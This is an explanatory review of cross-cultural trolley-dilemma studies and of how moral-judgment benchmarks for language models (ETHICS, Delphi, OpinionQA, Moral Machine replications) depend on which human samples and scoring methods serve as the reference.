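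Countries can rank the three actions in the same order but differ in the size of the gaps between them. For example, if approval of the switch, loop and footbridge actions were 80, 70 and 50 percent in one country and 60, 55 and 10 percent in another, the order would be the same, but the gap between the switch and the footbridge would be 30 points in the first and 50 in the second. Awad and colleagues found real differences of this kind, with approval differing between countries by more for some actions than for others. The gap between the switch and the loop was similar in all countries with large samples, but the gap between the loop and the footbridge varied more among those countries than among countries with small samples, which is the opposite of what chance would produce.

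Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in such dilemmas. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less willing than the English ones to act in the switch dilemma in particular.

The way researchers recruit people and ask the question may matter as much as the country. The table compares approval in three studies.

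| Percentage approving | Switch | Footbridge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues (2007), the original for *Many Labs 2* | 89 | 11 | 78 |
| Klein and colleagues | 71 | 17 | 54 |
| Awad and colleagues, average of 42 countries | 81 | 51 | 30 |

Approval of pushing the man was three times as high on the Moral Machine as in *Many Labs 2*. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that younger generations accept this sacrifice more often, with approval of about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. Age cannot explain the gap, because the participants in *Many Labs 2* were 22 or 23 on average and most took part around 2014. The wording of the question may explain part of it, because visitors to the Moral Machine website chose what the person who could push him should do, while participants in the other two studies judged whether the action was permissible. The website's visitors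 were also an unusual group.

To explain the differences between countries, Awad and colleagues examined relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships. They reasoned that people who cannot easily replace their friends avoid opinions that make them seem untrustworthy, such as approving of a sacrifice. Across 23 countries, relational mobility correlated with approval at 0.67 in the switch dilemma and 0.64 in the footbridge dilemma. The pattern came mostly from a few Asian countries, which may differ from the others in many other ways. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

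### Personal force and intention outside the West

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested whether personal force and intention affect moral judgements in different cultures. It repeated experiments by Greene and colleagues (2009) with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Each participant read one trolley dilemma and rated the action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

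The test of personal force compared pushing a man off a footbridge with a pole and dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. His death is a means of saving five people in both stories, but only the pole requires personal force. The test of intention compared the trapdoor dilemma with the ordinary switch dilemma.

Greene and colleagues had also found that personal force matters more when the harm is intended. To test this, the researchers used four stories, one for each combination of force and intention. In one, someone running to reach a switch accidentally knocks a man off the footbridge, which involves force but no intention to harm him. The researchers compared how much force lowered the ratings when the harm was intended with how much it lowered them when the harm was not.

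| Points on the nine-point scale | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop due to personal force | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Drop due to intention | 0.99 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Extra drop from force when harm is intended | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Extra drop, including people who knew such dilemmas | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.17 |

Personal force and intention each lowered ratings in all three clusters. The drop due to force was smallest in the West, where Greene and colleagues had first found it. Both effects also appeared in a second set of dilemmas, about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea.

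The combined effect was less consistent. Bago and colleagues called the evidence strong only if the data fit at least ten times better with an effect than without one. The Western result was well above this threshold, the Southern result was just below it at 9.4, and the Eastern result was inconclusive at 0.6. In the speedboat dilemmas, the extra drop was 0.64 points in the Western cluster and close to zero in the Southern and Eastern clusters.

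This is weak evidence that the combined effect is absent outside the West. The researchers had planned for 1,800 people per cluster after exclusions, but had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South, compared with 2,971 in the West. The Eastern estimate also changed from −0.11 to 0.85 when they included people familiar with such dilemmas. When they excluded nobody, they found strong evidence for the combined effect in the East in the trolley dilemmas.

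Bago and colleagues excluded an unusually large share of participants, 81 percent, from the main analysis, most often because they already knew this kind of dilemma. Others had failed attention checks or found the material confusing. Nineteen percent of Eastern participants reported confusion, about twice the Western share, so some of the apparent cultural difference may come from the translations or the difficulty of the stories. With no exclusions, the drop due to intention was about 40 to 60 percent as large as in the main analysis. Including people who knew the dilemmas barely changed the drop, so confusion and carelessness probably explain most of the difference.

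Bago and colleagues also predicted that the combined effect would be stronger in more collectivist cultures, but their planned tests were inconclusive. *Many Labs 2* and the Moral Machine data cannot settle this question because they do not separate force from intention as cleanly. A later review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, says the difference between the switch and footbridge dilemmas appeared in all 45 countries. This claim goes further than Bago and colleagues' main analysis, which tested the three clusters of countries and did not establish the effect in each country.

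### Differences between countries and differences within them

These studies say little about how far crowdworkers differ from the public of their own country, because the samples were not representative of their countries:

- In *Many Labs 2*, about 64 percent of participants were women, and the average age was 22 or 23. In one experiment where the researchers analysed undergraduates separately, they made up 4,599 of 8,000 participants.
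- Among the roughly 20,000 Moral Machine visitors who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had a college education. They were also fairly secular and left-leaning.
- Bago and colleagues recruited through university participant pools and platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Their participants were 26 years old on average.

A difference between two countries in these data could therefore reflect culture, recruitment or both. Chinese visitors to the Moral Machine may not differ from the Chinese population in the same ways that American visitors differ from the American population, which could make the two countries look more or less alike than they are. Comparing students in 36 places also cannot show whether older or more religious people in each place would respond differently.

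To measure the gap between crowdworkers and the public, researchers need to give both groups the same dilemma in the same country. The comparisons of Mechanical Turk with Prime Panels and Prolific nearly meet this requirement, but all their participants had volunteered.

Some evidence comes from a survey by Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), cited by Awad and colleagues, that used large random samples in the United States, China and Russia. Respondents in all three countries approved of the switch more often than the loop, so that part of the order does not depend on who visits a website or signs up for a study. Chinese respondents approved less often than Americans and Russians in all three dilemmas. A smaller study had found that Russians approved less often than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but the larger survey found no such difference between Russians and Americans.

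## Which evaluations of language models use differences and which use average answers

Whether crowdworkers' answers are a good reference for testing a language model depends on how researchers turn those answers into a score. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the model's judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' opinions. Another measure, used in 28 papers, was consistency, meaning whether a model gives the same judgment in similar cases or when asked again. Only 10 assessed whether the judgments were reasonable, regardless of what people had answered. The counts add up to more than 69 because some papers did more than one of these.

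The survey does not sort papers by whether their scores depend on average answers or differences, and a comparison with a reference standard can use either. Readers have to check how the researchers calculated a score to tell which kind it is.

### Two tests for any score

A simple way to find out what a score depends on is to change the human answers, keep the model's answers the same and recalculate the score. In the constant-shift test, every human answer rises by the same amount. In the uneven-shift test, only some human answers rise, such as those to questions about religion.

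Suppose researchers ask people about two acts, each with and without an excuse, and record the percentage who find the act acceptable. They also ask a model each question many times and record how often it answers "acceptable". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Percentage answering "acceptable" | Public | Every item +20 | Religious items +20 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a friend's wedding | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
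| Missing the wedding for a job interview | 70 | 90 | 70 | 75 |
| Missing a religious service | 35 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Missing the service for a job interview | 45 | 65 | 65 | 70 |

The next table scores the same model against each of the three sets of human answers.

| Score | Public | Every item +20 | Religious items +20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the effect of the excuse | 5 | 5 | 5 |
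| Error in the difference between wedding and service, without an excuse | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Correlation across the four items | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Mean distance | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Distance between answer distributions | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Agreement rate | 57.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy against majority labels | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Differences and correlations stay the same when every answer shifts by the same amount, but the other scores change. The effect of the excuse also stays the same under the uneven shift, because both versions of the story about the service are about religion and their answers rise together. The difference between the wedding and the service does change. A contrast is therefore safest when the two versions differ only in a detail that crowdworkers and the public treat alike.

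Mean distance is the average gap between the human and model percentages. For yes-or-no questions, it equals the distance between the answer distributions, but the two can differ when there are more than two answer options. The agreement rate is the average share of people who gave the model's more frequent answer. When more people answer "acceptable", this share rises on items where that is the model's more frequent answer and falls on the others. An equal shift in the human percentages on every item would have left the agreement rate unchanged if "acceptable" had been the model's more frequent answer on two of the four items, but it was on three.

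The model scores better when compared with the more secular answers in the last column, except on the effect of the excuse. If a model leans the same way as the crowdworkers whose answers serve as the reference, its score can hide that leaning.

### Labels that record only the majority view

A majority label records which answer more than half of the people gave, so it changes only if the share giving an answer crosses 50 percent. In the example, a rise of 20 points changed the labels for the two items about the service, where 35 and 45 percent had answered "acceptable". The same rise would not have changed the label for an item at 20 or 80 percent.

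The difference in religion between crowdworkers and the public could reverse a label only if the workers were fairly divided. Suppose that 40 percent of workers and 20 percent of the public have no religion, roughly as in Strange and colleagues' comparison, and that religious workers answer as religious people in general do. In the worst case, everyone who disagrees with the workers' majority is religious. If 95 percent of workers agree on a label, at least 93 percent of the public would agree with it. If 70 percent of workers agree, the public's majority could be as small as 60 percent. The label could reverse only if fewer than 62.5 percent of workers agree.

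Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, used labels that people largely agreed on for most of ETHICS, a benchmark with more than 130,000 examples. Mechanical Turk workers wrote short scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. They also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, keeping only stories with at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. Annotators in India matched 93.9 percent of the labels in the part on commonsense morality. Some of the mismatches may have been careless mistakes, so using labels from India would probably have changed only a few percent of the labels in that part.

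This filtering makes the labels more reliable by removing the questions whose answers depend most on who is asked. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive topics such as capital punishment. A high score on ETHICS is good evidence that a model can predict widely shared judgments, but weak evidence about how it would answer a question that divides religious and secular people.

Majority labels are less reliable when few people label each item. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three people from a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background labelled each of 500 items based on ETHICS. If 70 percent of a population would call an act wrong, most of a random group of three would call it wrong only 78 percent of the time. At 95 percent agreement, this would happen 99 percent of the time. The study also found that a model can agree with people on the labels while giving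 different moral grounds for them, a difference that an accuracy score does not measure.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a model, Delphi, on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated, white US crowdworkers. On new examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the workers' labels 92.8 percent of the time. This accuracy did not extend to all other cultures. For example, Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

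### Scores based on changes and comparisons

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi on contrasts, using 259 situations they wrote by adding context to simple acts. For example, Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. When added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's judgments always moved in the same direction. Agreement was 74.5 percent when the size of the change also had to match.

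A constant shift would not usually alter the direction of these changes. But Delphi sorts acts into classes (positive, neutral and negative), so a large shift could put both versions of a story in the same class and hide a change, as can happen when ratings reach the end of a scale.

One part of ETHICS also uses differences. Workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be, such as a first date where your mother insists that you text her and one where she insists on coming along. The model gives each scenario a number, and only the order of the numbers is scored. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this method partly because well-being has no natural zero, so adding the same amount to every value doesn't change what the values mean. They also told workers to rank the scenarios as a typical American would. The model is therefore compared with the workers' guess about what the public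 prefers, which may be closer to the truth about the public than the workers' own preferences would be.

In the parts of ETHICS on justice, duties and virtues, a model earns credit only if it classifies a whole group of similar examples correctly. For instance, if someone asks you to walk their dog, "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse, but "the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not. A model that accepts every excuse fails, so the score rewards sensitivity to small changes. Each label still records a majority view, which a shift in opinion could reverse if people were almost evenly split.

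According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, MoralBench, a benchmark from 2025, uses both yes-or-no and comparative questions to apply moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives an example of a comparative question, in which a model has to say whether it is more moral for a girl to tell a classmate that she seems to have gained weight or for a teenage girl to stare at a disfigured woman. Human consensus determines the correct answer. Both acts are unkind in a similar way, so a group that judges more harshly would probably choose the same answer. The answer would be more likely to vary between groups if the question compared an unkind act with a sacrilegious one.

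Researchers can also ask people to compare models directly. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked 590 Prolific participants to choose the better of two answers to moral problems on points such as how well each identified the morally important facts. The answers came from six models and from other Prolific participants. If every assessor had liked every answer a little more, the choices would have been the same. But 47 percent of the assessors had no religion, a far higher share than among US adults in the earlier comparisons. If secular people are less impressed by religious reasons, a model that offers them would rank lower with these assessors than with the public.

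### Scores based on ratings and distributions

The standard questionnaires from moral foundations theory produce average ratings. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave two of them to models and compared the results with human samples. In one, respondents rate how relevant general considerations, such as whether someone acted unfairly, are to right and wrong. In the other, they use a five-point scale to rate how wrong concrete acts are, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers.

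Crowdworkers' politics probably shift their answers to some questions on these questionnaires more than others. The political differences in *Many Labs 2* suggest that a liberal sample would tend to rate loyalty, authority and purity lower. Compared with such a sample, a model that answers like the average American would seem to rate authority and purity too highly. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 vignettes that researchers had already given to a sample of Americans, described in the paper as nationally representative. If that description is accurate, using this sample as the reference reduces the risk.

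Even with a population sample, the treatment of missing answers can shift some averages more than others. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) takes average opinions on moral topics from two international surveys, one covering 55 countries and the other 39. It converts answers to a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to +1 (always justifiable) and counts missing answers as 0. If 20 percent of people did not answer and the rest average −0.8, the overall average becomes −0.64. Averages for sensitive topics with many missing answers therefore move towards the middle more than others.

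Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared whole distributions of answers. Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a population sample, with weighted answers for the US public and 60 groups within it. They measured the least total movement, in steps along the scale, that would turn the model's distribution into the human one. This is the 1-Wasserstein distance, WD. For a question with *N* possible answers, the score is

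alignment = 1 − WD/(*N* − 1).

Suppose that half of the public chooses 1 and half chooses 4 on a four-point scale, while a model gives half of its answers as 2 and half as 3. Both average 2.5, but every answer has to move one step to make the distributions match, so the Wasserstein distance (WD) is 1 and the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The score therefore reflects that the model is more moderate than a divided public. Because the score depends on levels, it needs a population sample like the one behind OpinionQA.

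Comparing the models in that study with crowdworkers might have made some of them seem closer to public opinion than they were. Santurkar and colleagues found that the answers of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious people. All the models matched some groups poorly, including people over 65 and those who often attended religious services. These models are now old, but the same problem could affect any model trained on feedback from people similar to those in the comparison sample.

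Many recent benchmarks use answers from Reddit, whose users are neither crowdworkers nor a random sample of the public. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 51,776 judgments of 1,618 everyday dilemmas, taken from the comments on a Reddit forum. It compares the share of commenters who found each act acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The average gap was 0.25 for the best single models. It was small when commenters agreed and rose to about 0.34 when they were almost evenly divided.

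Chance explains some of this rise but leaves most of the 0.34 unexplained. There were 32 judgments per dilemma on average, and two random groups of that size would typically differ by about 0.10 if the population were evenly divided, or by about 0.04 if 95 percent of it agreed. The models also read versions that another model had rewritten, while the commenters had read the original posts, so some of the gap may come from the change of text.

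Scoring against a majority label would have hidden most of these gaps. If 52 percent of people find an act acceptable and a model always calls it acceptable, the model is scored as fully accurate, even though its share of "acceptable" answers is 48 points too high. Russo and colleagues' measure detects that error, but its result would also have differed if a different group of people had commented.

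Consistency scores compare a model with itself, so they don't depend on which people are sampled or how they answer. One test in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) presents the two options in each of 1,267 moral scenarios in both orders and counts how often the model's choice changes. But a model that always chose the worse option would be perfectly consistent, so the study measures the validity of judgments separately.

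The table applies the two tests to some of these evaluations.

| Evaluation | Human reference | Same shift for every item | Shift for religious items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, commonsense morality | Mechanical Turk workers and Reddit voters | Changes only near an even split | Changes only near an even split |
| ETHICS, ranked pairs | Mechanical Turk workers | No change | Can change if one scenario is about religion |
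| Delphi, accuracy | Mainly educated, white US crowdworkers | Changes only near an even split | Changes only near an even split |
| Delphi, direction of change | Study participants | Usually no change | Can change if the added context is religious |
| Moral foundations questionnaires, average ratings | Varies by study | Changes | Changes |
| OpinionQA | Population sample of US adults | Changes | Changes |
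| Russo and colleagues' dilemmas | Reddit commenters | Changes | Changes |
| Consistency when the order is reversed | None | No change | No change |

### If no human answer counts as correct

Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so no group's answer is the correct one to grade a model against. This objection to crowdsourced moral labels is more basic than the one critics often raise, that the workers do not represent the people a model will affect, because it would apply even to a perfect random sample.

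They add that combining many people's judgments can produce an inconsistent set of views. In this invented example, each of three people is consistent.

| | The act broke a promise | Breaking a promise is always wrong | The act was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that matched all three majority labels would score 100 percent and contradict itself.

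The objection is much weaker for ETHICS than for dilemmas that divide people almost evenly, because Snoswell and colleagues make an exception for extreme cases and most of the benchmark's scenarios are meant to be clear.

Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The same objection applies to evaluations that use differences, because people's responses to a change can also be mistaken. In the disease problem, for example, people switch programmes when only the wording changes. A model that switched as often as people do would predict them well, but its choices would be no more defensible than theirs.

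Researchers can still use a reference sample to describe whose answers a model's answers resemble, as Santurkar and colleagues do with OpinionQA. They say that its questions have no correct answers and warn developers against simply trying to raise the score, because a model that closely matched the public would also reproduce the public's prejudices. Jiang and colleagues likewise published their collection of judgments without endorsing them. For this purpose the average answers are themselves the result, so researchers need to name a population and sample it well. A sample of US adults also describes only the United States, and Haas, Bridgers and Manzini argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI deployed globally needs a new standard because of moral pluralism.

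Researchers can also use a sample to collect the range of views people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's coverage score as the share of people's views that it mentions, and its validity score as the share of its views that people hold. If people hold five views and a model gives four, three of which match, coverage is 60 percent and validity is 75 percent.

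These scores do not depend on how many people hold each view, but a view counts only if someone in the sample holds it. If 2 percent of the public holds a view, a random sample of 100 people will miss it 13 percent of the time. If the view is half as common among crowdworkers, a random sample of 100 crowdworkers will miss it 37 percent of the time. A model that mentioned a view the sample missed would lose marks for validity, even though some people do hold that view.

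Researchers can also use disagreement in human answers to test whether a model recognises a controversial question. For this purpose, Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 stories that had divided Reddit voters. Such a test depends on average answers, because crowdworkers may mostly agree on a question that divides the public evenly.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather judge whether a model is reasonable. They want its verdicts to be within an acceptable range, its reasons adequate, its mistakes understandable, and its judgments consistent across morally similar cases. Researchers have to decide which cases are similar, and checking whether a human sample judges them differently can help. If changing a name in a story doesn't change people's judgments but reverses the model's, the reversal needs a justification. Crowdworkers are probably good enough for this check on most stories,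 unless religious or older people would treat the changed detail differently.

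## Human moral experiments repeated on language models

Researchers can measure a contrast in a language model by giving it both versions of a human experiment. They usually ask for each answer in a fresh session, so that the model has no record of its earlier answers, and count each session as one participant. Answers can differ between sessions because a model chooses its words partly at random. Most of these experiments used models from 2022 to 2024, which developers have since replaced, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current models.

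In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight experiments with GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, asking each model for 100 answers in most experiments. One was the side-effect experiment, in which a company chairman approves a profitable programme without caring that it will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it.

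*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) repeated 14 experiments from *Many Labs 2* with about 1,000 sessions of GPT-3.5 for each. One of the experiments compared diverting the trolley with pushing the man.

| Percentage answering yes | Harm | Help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect intentional: people in the original experiment | 82 | 23 | 59 |
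| Side effect intentional: GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

| Percentage answering yes | Divert | Push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice permissible: people in *Many Labs 2* | 71 | 17 | 54 |
| Sacrifice permissible: GPT-3.5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The models' answers changed in the same direction as people's in both experiments, but the change was too large in one and too small in the other. GPT-3.5 was also 35 points less likely than people to approve of diverting the trolley, so a researcher who compared only approval levels would have seen a serious mismatch.

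In another of the eight experiments, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland judged whether someone had broken a rule. The stories varied whether the person violated the rule's wording, whether they defeated its purpose, and whether that purpose was good or bad. Defeating a good purpose raised the students' ratings by 2.02 points, compared with 0.35 for a bad one. Defeating the purpose also affected all four models' ratings more when the purpose was good.

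A model may do well on a famous experiment because its training text included the results. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a new story for *Road Rage Against the Machine*, in which a delivery vehicle driven by either a person or an automated system swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. In November 2023 they gave it to 259 people recruited online in China and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The people and both models blamed the automated system more than the human driver, and memory of a published result can't explain the match because the story was new.

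### When a model gives the same answer every time

Researchers often report a contrast in standard deviations, as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average in one condition − average in the other) / standard deviation within conditions.

If a model gives the same answer every time, the standard deviation is zero and *d* is undefined. If its answers vary only slightly, *d* can be very large. For yes-or-no answers, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share answering yes. The human answers of 82 and 23 percent about the chairman give a *d* of about 1.5. Answers of 98 and 2 percent would give about 6.9, more than four times as large, although the difference in percentage points would grow only from 59 to 96.

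Park and colleagues could not analyse six of their 14 experiments as planned because GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a central question at least 99 percent of the time. They call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered contested questions as uniformly as people would answer 2 + 2. Three of the other eight experiments gave the same result as *Many Labs 2*, which in one case was no effect.

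Chu and colleagues' data show how much low spread in ratings can distort a comparison. People and models rated the driver's blame from 1 to 10. The last column divides each difference by the human standard deviation instead of the model's.

| Blame | Person driving | Automated system | Difference | Standard deviation | Published *d* | Difference / human standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
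| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 2.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 0.78 | 1.31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 1.15 |

The effect in GPT-3.5 was more than twice as large as in people by the published *d*, but about a third smaller in points on the scale. GPT-4's effect was about five times the human one by *d*, but only about twice as large in points. The figures in points are more informative because they compare how much the change of driver shifted the answers.

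*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) reports an even more extreme value. It compared 30 people with two GPT-3.5 models on dilemmas in which the harm is either direct and personal, like pushing a man, or impersonal, like flipping a switch. The people and both models endorsed the impersonal sacrifices more often. The effect size (*d*) was 0.69 in people, 2.23 in the older model and 12.11 in the newer one. Two percentages can differ by at most 100 points, so a *d* of 12.11 requires a standard deviation of about 8 points or less. The value mostly reflects how little the newer model's answers varied, and it cannot mean that personal harm affected the model's answers 18 times as much as people's.

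Low spread does not account for all of the exaggeration. In the chairman experiment, the contrast was larger in three models than in people even when measured in percentage points. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o also exaggerated people's tendency to judge competence from faces, including on nine-point scales. Although this is a social rather than a moral judgment, the result suggests that a yes-or-no format was not the only cause of the exaggeration.

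The spread of a model's answers also depends on a setting called temperature, *T*. The model gives each possible next word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and chooses that word with probability

*e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σₖ *e*^(*z*ₖ/*T*).

When a model answers with one word, yes or no, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers yes 90 percent of the time in one condition and 10 percent in the other.

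| Temperature | First condition | Second condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 97.6 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50 |

The researcher's choice of temperature changes both the levels and the contrast, even when the model and the story stay the same. Park and colleagues used a temperature of 1. After a few trials, Almeida and colleagues used 1.2 for GPT-4 and between 0.85 and 0.95 for the other models. They recommend that future studies vary temperature systematically.

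Even at a well-chosen temperature, running many sessions with one model is closer to asking one person the same question many times than to asking many people. Park and colleagues tried to create a more varied group by telling GPT-3.5 to answer as people of randomly chosen ages, races, religions and education levels. In all 982 usable sessions, it still called pushing the man impermissible.

### Levels that leave no room for a contrast

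A ceiling effect can hide a difference between conditions in a model, as it can in people. In one *Many Labs 2* experiment, people chose whether to travel to a distant shop to save money on either a cheap item or an expensive one. Forty-nine percent would go for the cheap item and 32 percent for the expensive one. GPT-3.5 chose to go every time in both versions, though the price may still have slightly shifted the model's underlying scores.

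Changing the order of the options can reveal a difference between two versions of a question. One experiment offered a choice between money and a kiss from a favourite film star. In one version the chosen prize was certain, and in the other there was a 1 percent chance of receiving it. GPT-3.5 chose the kiss every time in both versions. When Park and colleagues listed the money first, it still chose the certain kiss every time but chose the unlikely one only 54 percent of the time. The difference between the versions rose from 0 to 46 percentage points, although the new order did not change the question's meaning.

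Reversing the order of the options changed three of the nine uniform answers tested. GPT-3.5 described itself as strongly conservative in 99.6 percent of sessions, and as strongly liberal in 99.3 percent when the scale was reversed. Its answer on pushing the man barely changed, so that answer probably reflected the content of the story. Almeida and colleagues also reversed the political scale for the newer models, which answered "moderate" nearly every time in either order.

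### The Moral Machine and the labels on the options

The Moral Machine website also ran a conjoint experiment, a design that the replications comparing crowdworkers with the public did not include. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups varied at random in species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were obeying the crossing signal.

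Researchers summarise the choices with the average marginal component effect, which is how much a feature changes a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features. If people spare humans in 80 percent of choices between humans and pets, and pets in 20 percent, the effect of being human is 60 percentage points. Each choice spares exactly one group, so two human samples that differ only in overall leniency would give the same effects.

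In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) gave written versions of the Moral Machine scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, using 10,000 scenarios for GPT-4 and 50,000 for each of the others. Takemoto compared the models' preferences with those of the Moral Machine website's self-selected visitors. Like the visitors, most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. GPT-4 favoured humans, larger groups and people who obeyed the law more strongly than the visitors did. Unlike the visitors, all the models except Llama 2 slightly favoured less fit people over athletes.

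Some of the mismatches may be reading errors. PaLM 2 tended to save the smaller group, but when Takemoto asked for its reasons, its responses often included the explanation that this would cause fewer deaths. Using a different group of human participants would not have corrected that error.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2", the labels Takemoto used, to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". This goes too far for a contrast that survives rewording, such as GPT-3.5's refusal to approve of pushing the man, but it is a serious objection to Takemoto's smaller effects. If a model picks "Case 1" in a third of scenarios regardless of what they describe, and the groups are equally likely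 to appear in either position, every effect shrinks by a third.

The same doubt applies to omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from doing nothing over similar harm from acting. According to *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people, along with more altruistic answers to collective action problems. If the question is always "Would you act?", a model that tends to answer "no" will seem to prefer inaction. Researchers can separate this tendency from omission bias by also wording the same choice so that "no" means acting.

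### Contrasts that disappear or reverse

Almeida and colleagues' experiment on consent described people who agreed to a medical procedure, to sex or to a police search. Some thought the decision through, some could have but didn't, and some were incapable of doing so. On a seven-point scale, human participants rated consent as slightly more valid when people could have reflected but didn't (6.38) than when they did (5.98). The three models with enough usable answers showed the opposite pattern. The human difference narrowly missed significance in Almeida and colleagues' analysis, however (*p* = 0.052).

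An experiment on causal judgment tested a more complicated pattern, using a story in which Billy and Suzy arrive at an office together and set off a motion detector. If the detector needs two people, participants call Billy more of a cause when he was forbidden to come than when he was allowed to. If one person is enough, they call him less of a cause when he was forbidden. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro called him more of a cause when he was forbidden in both situations. Claude 2.1's and Llama 2's judgments shifted in the same direction as people's in both, but the estimates for the one-person detector were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

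This pattern is an interaction, because the effect of breaking the rule depends on how the detector works. Models seem to reproduce interactions less often than simple contrasts. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 repeated 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Interactions found in human samples can also be hard to replicate, so some of these failures may be due to the original findings rather than the model.

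In four stories about unavoidable accidents, Mechanical Turk workers had judged a driverless car's action as more intentional than a human driver's. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged the car's action as less intentional, by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and usually explained that a car has no intentions. The difference might also reverse between human samples if many people in some samples, but few in others, believe that cars have no intentions.

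In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested more recent models at Harvard's Allen Lab in April 2025, running 15 sessions per model. They used three kinds of choice. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as workers' safety and environmental protection. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as safety against profit. A routine trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay and a shorter commute. In earlier research, people found tragic trade-offs the hardest and taboo ones the easiest.

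| Average difficulty | Tragic | Routine | Taboo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.60 | 5.61 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.20 | 5.42 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4o | 5.37 | 4.88 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3.2 90b | 3.60 | 3.80 | 1.60 |

All four models rated taboo trade-offs as the easiest, as people do. On average, the models' contrast between tragic and routine trade-offs did not match the human one, and in Claude it was clearly reversed. GPT-4o reproduced the full human order in 13 of its 15 sessions, so the models differ in a way the average does not show.

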